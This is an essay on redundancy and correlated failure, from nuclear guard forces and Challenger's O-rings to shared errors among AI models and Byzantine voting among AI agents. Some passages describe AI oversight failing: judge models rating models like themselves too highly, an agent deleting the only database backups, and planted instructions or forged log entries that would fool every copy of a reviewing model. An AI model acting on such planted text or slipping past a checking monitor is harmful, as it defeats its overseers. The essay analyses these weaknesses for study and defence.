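In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave operators little time to intervene. A safety device is one more part that can interact with the others. According to Farnam Street, a safety device at the Fermi nuclear reactor broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, nearly causing a meltdown.

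After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, and gave three possible reasons. An added component may cause a failure that disables all the others (common-mode error). People may do less because they expect others to do the work (social shirking). Or an organisation may take greater risks because it feels protected (overcompensation).

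Sagan illustrates common-mode error with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this kind. Suppose also that each engine fails on one flight in 100 and that a plane can fly on any one engine.

| Engines | Crashes per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 12.0 |
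| 4 | 15.9 |

A plane is safer with two engines than with one, but a third engine makes it more dangerous than a single-engine plane. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or four.

Each extra engine can itself cause total failure, so the danger grows with the number of engines. This is worse than in the beta-factor model, where extra nodes eventually stop helping but do no harm.

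Engines can also fail together because of something outside the plane. Downer, who studies how regulators think about redundancy, describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean on 24 June 1982. The ash reached every engine, and the plane began losing power from all four. Downer argues that relying on redundancy leads regulators to predict imperfectly how much protection it gives in practice.

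In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) agree that redundant components rarely fail independently, because they may bear the same external loads. They find that adding one generally still lowers the probability of failure, although the gain may not justify the cost.

A guard who secretly works for the attackers is the guard force's equivalent of the burning engine, and hiring more guards raises the chance of hiring one. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can cope better with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, they are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards makes little difference. A larger force can also apply a "two-man rule", which forbids anyone to be alone where a single insider could cause a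 catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule.

Bunn's reply treats a traitor much as a Byzantine protocol does, by making sure that one faulty member cannot do decisive harm. The two-man rule works like a client that waits for two matching replies, and both protect against one traitor but not against two who work together. The engine example has no such remedy, because a burning engine can destroy its neighbours whatever they do.

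### The second O-ring

Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the Challenger launch. A joint in the shuttle's rocket booster had two rubber seals called O-rings, and its designers intended the second to hold if hot gas burned through the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, worried that cold weather would stiffen the first ring. All four senior Thiokol managers supported a postponement at first, but according to Sagan, they reversed their position when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

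The weather was colder than at any previous launch, and both rings failed. Each was meant to back up the other, but the cold affected both. The four managers were also not fully independent, because the same argument changed all their minds. Requiring them to agree unanimously gave no protection against a mistake they all shared.

Why NASA's managers decided to launch Challenger is still disputed. The official investigation suggested that pressure to launch had led them to stretch the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that they had followed the rules, and that under NASA's procedures they had learned to accept a risk unless somebody could prove it was extreme. Sagan answers that neither account fully explains why nobody asked for more time, and that faith in the second O-ring does. One of the managers later recalled reasoning this way, so the backup clearly influenced the decision.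 But his recollection doesn't show that the managers would have postponed the launch if there had been only one ring. Vaughan's explanation could also be right, because the backup may have been one reason NASA classed the risk as acceptable under its procedures.

### Leaving the work to others

Social shirking is the mechanism that has no equivalent in ordinary machines, because it depends on people knowing that they have colleagues as backup. Sagan points out that writers on technical reliability rarely allow for this awareness.

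In his numerical illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with two other assumptions, in which each extra guard multiplies everybody's effectiveness by 0.85 or by 0.95. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails to stop it, and the guards' failures are independent, the chances of stopping the attack are as follows:

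| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies by 0.85 | Each multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A force of six guards is useless under Sagan's assumption, but much better than one guard under either of Bunn's. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that having a handful of guards makes each one worthless. He adds that guards might even try harder when there are more of them. Some guards at American nuclear plants had admitted that they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force could change that.

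But Bunn lists other ways hurried expansion could reduce quality, such as overtime that exhausts existing guards and weaker background checks on new ones. He says no public data show how strong any of these effects are. The best available evidence would come from exercises in which mock attackers use harmless weapons, but guards know when an exercise is taking place, so shirking would be least likely to show up there.

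*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models the problem as a game between a political leader and the agencies that carry out her policies. The leader chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. Each agency has its own preferences and decides what to do or how hard to work. Redundancy can help the leader if the agencies don't share her aims, but it is less useful if even one of them nearly does. Several agencies may also achieve less than one, because each can leave the work to the others. If the leader can take the task away from an agency that performs badly, she may not need a second one.

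A textbook game, simpler than Ting's, shows how a backup can make failure more likely. Each agency gains four units if anybody does a certain job, and an agency that does the job loses one unit. An agency on its own always does it. When several agencies share the job, they must decide separately, without agreeing whose turn it is. If all of them follow the same strategy, they reach a stable balance when each expects the others to leave the job undone a quarter of the time, because working and waiting then have the same expected benefit.

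| Agencies | Chance that a given agency leaves the job | Chance that nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |

The agencies decide independently, so their failures are statistically independent too. Redundancy still backfires because p, the probability that any one agency fails, rises with the number of agencies, n. The formula pⁿ is correct in every row of the table, but calculating p for a single agency and raising it to the tenth power understates the chance that all ten fail. The remedy is to assign the job to one agency and have another take over only if the first fails. PBFT similarly names one leader and gives the backups timers.

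*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Officials in the model hire guards whenever the public feels insecure, but their capacity to supervise guards stays the same. As the force grows, more infiltrators get in. Security improves at first, then declines before it reaches the desired level, and officials respond by hiring still more guards. Shirking wastes effort and makes this worse. Overcompensation alone does not reverse the gains in security, but it leaves the facility more exposed to a common-mode error.

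The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not that it describes any real guard force. The reversal depends on the assumption that supervision never expands, and Ghaffarzadegan notes that supervision would need to grow with the force. He also cites a reply by Yellman, who thinks Sagan overemphasises the pitfalls of redundancy.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few accidents, and they seem to rely heavily on redundancy. The best-known study, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. There, many people follow each landing over several channels and check one another's decisions. According to a passage from Sagan in Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe*, many social scientists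 and security analysts came to regard redundancy as a requirement for "high reliability organizations".

The carriers are evidence against a pessimistic reading of Sagan and Ting. Their crews know that others are checking their work, and they apparently don't relax because of it. So people can back each other up without shirking enough to cancel the benefit, at least under military discipline and when their colleagues' lives are at stake.

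It is much harder to say how far redundancy explains the good record. Rochlin and his colleagues did not compare the carriers with similar ships that had fewer checks, so training, discipline or constant practice might account for much of the success. They also chose organisations that were already performing well, so they would have missed any unsuccessful ones with just as many overlapping checks.

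A good record can't establish a very low accident rate either. As with tests of a program, it would take about 46,000 safe landings to show with 99% confidence that no more than one in 10,000 goes wrong. Even then, this holds only if the landings are comparable and don't share a danger that hasn't yet appeared. The space shuttle also had a record of successful launches before Challenger's last launch in January 1986, but none had taken place in such cold weather.

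*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both sides of this debate for vague concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but the specification may be dangerous. Ariane 5's inertial units, for example, were following their specification when they shut down.

### How far the parallel with computers goes

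Redundant organisations and Byzantine protocols are both meant to get reliable results from unreliable members, and neither works if too many members fail at once. The Bay Area's buses and trains covered for each other because their strikes and breakdowns didn't coincide. A joint strike would have stopped both, just as a bug in every replica can make all the replicas fail together.

Organisation theory usually deals with simpler failures, though. A passenger can see that the buses aren't running and take a train, so one working service is enough, as it is for computers with fail-stop faults. Heimann's reviewers may be wrong, but each gives one answer, and the example assumes that somebody counts them honestly. Von Neumann's faulty parts can't send conflicting messages either, because when a line splits, every branch carries the same signal. None of these theories covers an agency that tells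 a legislature one thing and a ministry another, the behaviour that gives Byzantine agreement its one-third limit.

Real organisations conceal failures. *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents, describes how engineers at the Sandia laboratory have to fight an organisational tendency to cover failures up. A backup that has secretly failed is more dangerous than a missing one, because other people rely on it when they take risks.

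Organisation theory also has no proven equivalent of the Byzantine limit of one-third, which concerns the number of faulty members and involves no probabilities. Von Neumann proved a limit of one-sixth, but it concerns the probability that each part fails, and his proof assumes that failures are independent. To prove something similar to the Byzantine limit for an agency, a theorist would have to specify which messages its staff can send and what counts as a faulty member of staff. That is difficult even in a well-documented case like Challenger. If Vaughan is right that the managers followed the rules, they resemble PBFT replicas that all run the same mistaken program, and none of them was faulty by Castro and Liskov's definition.

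People also differ from replicas in how they respond to having a backup. A PBFT replica follows the same protocol in a group of four as in a group of 40, so a designer can treat its failure rate as fixed and consider only how failures coincide. Adding a person to an organisation can change how often everyone else fails. Blockchains fall between the two, because people run the validators and can save money by neglecting them. Ethereum's protocol therefore reduces the deposits of validators that don't vote during a long interruption, which gives their operators a reason not to leave the voting to others.

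Unlike replicas, people also discuss the question itself. The rival plans in Minneapolis–St Paul led to a design that neither agency had started with, whereas a Byzantine protocol can only choose among the values its members propose. But discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them, and reviewers who confer are no longer independent. If discussion gave the two launch reviewers' errors a correlation of 0.5, it would have to cut each reviewer's error rate from 10% to about 2% for them to approve as few unsafe launches as two reviewers who had never spoken.

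## How alike are the errors of AI models?

AI models can make the same mistake without exchanging any information. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Designers often ask one model several times, or several models once each, and take the most common answer. How much this helps depends on how often the answers are wrong on the same questions.

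### Asking one model several times

Samples are answers drawn separately from one model. On any given question they are independent, because no sample can influence another. Across many questions, though, they tend to be wrong together because some questions are harder than others. Separately written programs tend to fail together for the same reason.

Suppose every question has two possible answers. On 90% of the questions, a sample is wrong with probability 0.05, and on the other 10% it is wrong with probability 0.8. A single sample is then wrong 12.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8).

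| Samples in the vote | Majority is wrong | Majority is wrong, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| Very many | 10% | 0% |

A vote of seven samples reduces the error rate on the easy questions from 5% to 0.02%, but raises it on the hard questions from 80% to 97%. As the number of samples grows, the overall error rate approaches 10%, the share of questions on which the model is usually wrong. In this example, five samples are slightly better than seven.

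In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove the same result for questions with more than two possible answers. The vote converges on the model's most common answer to each question, so the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

They tested this on 13 fairly small models, using groups of up to 30 samples. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time on average, and a vote among five samples was right 34.1% of the time. At least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems, but voting doesn't identify which one. Their formula predicted voting results to within half a percentage point on average.

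Most of the models had to give an answer before explaining it, which kept their accuracy low. When the samples could read one another's responses and revise their own, the accuracy of groups of five rose to 61.9%. The gain was almost the same with one other sample in the group (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). Fortuna and Bertalanič think much of it came from the chance to reason before answering again, rather than from consultation.

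### Averaging numerical estimates

The same limit applies when a group averages numbers instead of voting. A Fermi question asks for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Errors can span several powers of ten, so researchers measure them on a logarithmic scale. For N samples of one model, the mean squared error is

(average squared bias) + (average variance) / N

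A model's bias on a question is how far its typical answer is from the truth, and its variance measures how much its samples scatter around that answer. Averaging samples reduces only the variance. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error. A single sample was within a factor of ten of the truth 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 samples was that close 33.4% of the time.

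*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, the correlation between two samples from one model lay between −0.010 and 0.032, as expected for independent errors. Without that subtraction, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 across four sets of questions.

A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent estimates that would reduce variance as much as N correlated ones:

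N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.906, 30 samples from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. On the same set of questions, the errors of different models had a lower correlation, 0.591, but 30 different models would still be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. The errors of models from the same family were not detectably more alike than those of other models. Faulty reference answers would also make every model look wrong in the same direction, but they appear to explain little of the shared error here, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed it by only about 5%.

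### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of different models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

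| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, on average | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so a designer who went by the developers' names would have assumed the models were independent.

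Kim and colleagues then estimated the effect of each shared feature, holding the others constant. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often than two average models.

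These figures don't show that the models reason alike. The 33% and 13% are calculated as if all the wrong options were equally tempting, but question writers try to make some of them plausible. Human candidates would probably tend to choose the same wrong options too. A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, because good models all choose the correct answer and are counted as making the same error. As models improve, questions with mistaken keys make up more of their remaining "errors", which could explain part of the link with accuracy.

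The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. Two models that each get 10% of questions wrong might both be wrong on 1% of questions or on the same 10%, and the agreement rate could be 60% in either case. Designers of a voting system need to know both the agreement rate and how often the models are wrong together.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error doesn't explain the whole difference. But applying to more firms gave applicants little protection against a mistake the models shared.

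### Allowing for accuracy

Good models agree with one another partly because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore start from a measure of similarity that subtracts this effect:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, the score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between the 82% expected by chance and the maximum of 100%. Goel and colleagues refine this score by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model assigns to every option.

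Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two sets of questions, the more accurate models had more similar errors. The researchers considered whether this was because strong models fail only on hard questions and hard questions produce similar answers. Similarity rose only slightly with difficulty, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend. They did not rule out tempting wrong options as a cause, because their calculation of expected agreement, like Kim and colleagues', assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly.

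Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work, because a judge that makes the same mistake will accept it as correct. In Goel and colleagues' tests, nine judge models marked the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen series, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Meta model 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the judge's own company.

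### Newer models

The models in those two studies are now old, but more recent measurements show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares AI models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44. By the formula for averaging, the six are worth about 1.9 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help, since the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

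Pairs that combined one of these leading models with a less accurate open model had a correlation of only 0.07. That alone doesn't justify giving the open models a vote, because a weak judge makes many errors that a strong one avoids, which lowers the correlation without making the group more accurate.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It measured how often every model was wrong, because a vote can't produce a correct answer that no model gave. Every model was wrong on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. As with nodes that fail in groups, correlations between pairs don't determine how often many models fail at once.

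That result depends on 17 problems, and Chen's 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The grading was automatic, so any problem with a wrong reference answer, or one the grader misread, would also count as a failure of all 67 models.

In a smaller comparison of 15 models, Chen found slightly higher correlations within a model family than between families, 0.53 against 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder one. The best single model was right on 92.3% of the questions in the mixture, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Chen tried four methods of predicting which model would be right on each question, but none reliably beat always using the best model.

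### Forecasts and surprising outcomes

Errors can also be correlated because of the world rather than the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of events in 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three amounted to a single oracle with some noise.

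He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters therefore share part of every error because they face the same outcome. Suppose they both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Whichever way it lands, both are off by 0.5 in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither has made a mistake.

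Unrelated forecasts can also produce a high correlation between errors. Suppose two people predict fair coin tosses, each independently saying 23% or 77% at random. The shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's errors, and the person's random choice contributes 0.073 (0.27²). The correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.073), or 0.77, the same value Spiro found for the models.

Spiro's other results allow a rough estimate of how much of the models' shared error came from the outcomes. The models' mean squared errors were between 0.161 and 0.183, and the Metaculus community's was 0.084. If the community's forecasts were as good as the available information allowed, 0.084 is the error due to outcomes nobody could have foreseen. That is about two-thirds of the error the models had in common. Without it, the models' departures from the community's forecasts still have a correlation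 of about 0.5 with one another.

So the models probably did share mistakes, though fewer than the 0.77 correlation suggests. The estimate assumes that they knew nothing the community didn't, which is doubtful because some of the outcomes may have been in their training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions for this reason, and leaving them out barely changed the correlation. He compares the correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research rather than from the same questions. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts for all 568 questions.

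All three models also overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't include this, because it measures only how each model's errors vary around its average error. Averaging the three forecasts would still give a result about 11 points too high on average.

### Fifteen models and Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 5 October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and the worst answered 57.7% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

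Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor result to correlated errors. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but the vote did better than the average model, which scored 74.6%, and beat 11 of the 15 models. It would therefore have helped someone who didn't know in advance which models were good.

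The vote scored lower than Gemini, the best model, because weaker models shared errors that Gemini avoided, and there were enough of them to outvote it. Both the weaker models' lower accuracy and the correlation between errors are needed to explain this result. If the 15 models had kept the same accuracies but erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. If all 15 had scored 90.5% and always made the same errors, their vote would also have scored 90.5%.

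*Hidden Clones* (2026) describes the same problem among 17 models that answer questions about pictures. Five of the 17 belonged to one family. On 2.5% of the questions the best model was right but the majority was wrong, and the paper attributes this to correlated errors within families. Overall, a weighted vote scored 86.7%, barely above the best model's 86.3%.

Random guessing would produce about the same figure as the 98.4% in the Colombian study, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answer. If 15 people each picked one of four options at random, at least one of them would be right on about 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). When Chen rewrote multiple-choice science questions so that the models had to produce their own answers, all the models were wrong on the same 12.7% of them.

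Some of the errors came from the questions themselves. A few of the hardest questions were about a document the models hadn't been given or a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Such questions lower every model's score, but they reveal little about whether the models reason alike.

### A million steps without an error

Voting among samples of one model can work extremely well if the model is usually right at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system, MAKER, correctly made all 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, where a single wrong move would have spoiled the run.

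MAKER asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, for one move at a time. Each request contained only the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure for choosing the next move. The model had to return the move and the resulting position. MAKER kept drawing samples until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with one another, the correct answer wins with probability

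1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. Suppose a sample is wrong once in 1,000 times. Using one sample per move would produce about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%.

This calculation assumes that every move is equally hard. That was nearly true here because every move followed the same procedure and each request started afresh, without a long record of earlier moves. The model's error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. MAKER also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because they often came from samples in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

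Discarding these answers helped mainly by making errors less correlated. When they were kept, the first two samples were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. In an earlier test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. That is good evidence against a strong correlation, but with perhaps ten errors in each run, the test could have missed a weaker correlation.

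A few moves were still much harder than the rest, for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 votes. In both published examples of wrong answers for that move, the model treated the wrong end of a list as the top of a peg and so moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The two answers gave different resulting positions, so they counted as different answers and split the votes for the wrong move.

Meyerson and colleagues describe this as a test of execution rather than insight, because they supplied the strategy. They warn that one step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail. If the model had been wrong 60% of the time on one move, always in the same way, MAKER would have had a 77% chance of choosing the wrong move. Requiring a lead of ten votes instead of three would have raised that chance to 98%.

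## Do Byzantine guarantees hold among AI agents with the same training?

The theorems apply to AI agents as they do to any other nodes, but their guarantees hold only while at most f agents are faulty. Agents with the same training can easily exceed that limit, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Researchers have nevertheless begun to build Byzantine protocols and voting schemes for groups of agents. How well these seem to work depends heavily on what the researchers count as a fault.

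### What counts as a faulty agent

When a group of AI agents uses a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, each agent is a node, and its messages are votes for an answer or an action. A fault is a wrong or harmful vote.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent freeing disk space for a database. The agent finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress, and decides to delete the contents. But the folder holds the only copies that could be used to restore the database. If four copies of this agent voted on the deletion using PBFT and all misread the name in the same way, they would approve it.

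Suppose four AI agents with the same training follow the protocol but wrongly agree to delete the backups. Castro and Liskov would count none of them as faulty because they all followed the protocol, so the guarantee would hold even though the backups were deleted. Schneider would count all four as faulty, and only by using his definition can the designer see that the group exceeded its limit of one fault.

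Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, take a view close to Schneider's. They count an agent as Byzantine if it is malicious or if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers, since the other agents can't tell the two apart. This makes faults much more common than in ordinary computing, because p becomes the model's error rate. If four agents are each wrong on 5% of questions, two or more are wrong on the same question 1.4% of the time, even when their errors are independent.

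### How shared training defeats the premise

Four copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to misread the same phrases. Agents have to read a proposal to review it, and He and Yu warn that an attacker can hide instructions in the proposal or in the logs submitted as evidence. Wording that manipulates one copy will probably manipulate the others that read it. The attacker then needs only one message, whereas taking over f + 1 well-separated servers requires f + 1 break-ins.

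The group may also look most confident when it is wrong. Suppose four agents each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about eight times in a million. If a fifth of each agent's errors come from a shared flaw that makes them all wrong on the same questions, a unanimous answer is wrong 1.2% of the time, about 1,500 times as often. With ten agents the figure rises to 1.5%, because each added agent makes it more likely that an independent error will break a correct unanimous vote, while agents with the shared flaw still give the same wrong answer.

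Some safeguards make the problem of shared flaws worse. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) suggests that a supervisor should restart or replace any AI module that disagrees with the others too often. This works if the dissenting module is broken, but if the majority share a flaw, the supervisor will remove the one module that doesn't have it.

The theorems still stand, but shared training makes it unreasonable to expect that no more than f agents will be faulty.

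### Counting model families instead of agents

If any one model family can fail as a whole, each family is a fail-prone set, meaning a set of agents that may all fail together. No three fail-prone sets may together include every agent, so the agents must come from at least four families. Even a hundred agents from three families are not enough. If each agent has one vote and the protocol uses an ordinary threshold, each family must also supply less than a third of the agents. Allowing for two families to fail at once raises the minimum to seven families.

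The requirement is lower if the agents don't have to agree among themselves. When a trusted program counts every vote, three families are enough to withstand the failure of one, as long as each has less than half the votes. Most systems of AI agents have such a program at the centre, which the designer then has to protect.

Even agents from four model families may not fail independently. Measured errors overlap almost as much between some companies' models as among one company's models. He and Yu point out that models from different families may share sources of training data, and that validators may also have the same prompts or retrieve the same documents. If agents from all four families accept the same forged log entry, they can all become faulty at once, which no protocol can tolerate.

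### A proposal to run AI systems by consensus

deVadoss and Artzt propose that important decisions should go to several AI modules instead of one. Tolerating one faulty module takes four, and therefore about four times the computation. One module proposes an output, and the others exchange messages about it in the same three phases as PBFT. They recommend modules with different designs, training data and hardware, ideally from different suppliers.

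PBFT doesn't evaluate the content of proposals, so an AI version needs an extra rule requiring each module to work out its own answer and support the leader's only if the two match. But good answers to an open-ended question can differ in wording or substance. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing outputs to something the modules can compare, such as a short list of commands.

In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, a self-driving car has five modules. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, and one classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, and they treat this as a success because the lone module was mistaken. But the votes would be the same if the object were a person and the four modules had learned the same mistake from similar data. Majority voting is also a poor rule for this decision because braking for a bag does far less harm than hitting a person.

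deVadoss and Artzt recognise the underlying problem. They write that if a single design flaw can affect more than f modules, "the guarantee is void", and that modules with the same bias could consistently agree on a bad decision. They report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how much diversity a designer can get by buying from different suppliers.

### Groups that cannot agree on a number

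Agents can agree on a wrong answer only if they can reach agreement at all. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether they can, using a game in which no answer was better than any other. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round it sent a number and a short justification to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. To succeed, all the honest agents had to hold the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

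In 600 runs with no Byzantine agents, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. All the agents used one of two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, compared with 33.3% for groups of 16. Telling the larger model's agents that some of the others might be malicious reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

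Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest ones, and the groups succeeded even less often. The Byzantine agents could not send different messages to different recipients, the behaviour that makes the generals' problem hard. The groups usually failed by timing out and rarely stopped on an invalid result.

A very simple program would have succeeded in every run without Byzantine agents by having each agent adopt the smallest number from the first round. Theorems about agreement show that a correct procedure exists, but a model instructed to cooperate isn't following one, and the agents' shared training didn't make up for that.

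*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether a classical procedure would help. The experiments used 15 honest agents running a small Llama model from Meta, and added Byzantine agents told to pull the others towards high or low numbers. With 15 honest agents, the one-third limit allows up to seven Byzantine agents. In one set of ten trials per condition, the honest agents reached agreement in seven trials when there were no Byzantine agents, in one when there were two, and in three when there were four. When there were six or nine Byzantine agents, allowing 30 rounds instead of ten didn't help.

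They then put a filter in front of each agent. If the group has to tolerate f Byzantine agents, the filter discards the f highest and f lowest numbers before the agent sees them. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in nearly every trial, even when it allowed for six Byzantine agents and there were none. Unfiltered groups in that case agreed only six times out of ten.

The filter also kept working when there were more Byzantine agents than the theorem allows. Anand and Pappas explain that the theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible attacker, and their attackers were not very sophisticated. The attackers had not been told about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which it removes, but it would have let through numbers inside the honest agents' range.

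In this game, sharing a bias doesn't hurt the agents, because every number is equally good. The same filter could do harm if one answer were correct. Suppose seven agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. Five from one family estimate 40, and two from another estimate 10. A filter designed to tolerate two faults removes the two lowest and two highest numbers, which discards both correct answers and leaves 40, 40 and 40.

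Designers can avoid failures to agree by having ordinary software run the protocol and asking the model only for its vote. The software will then reach a decision reliably, but it can't ensure that the votes are correct.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that their method works when six out of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. This doesn't refute the one-third limit, because they were solving a different problem.

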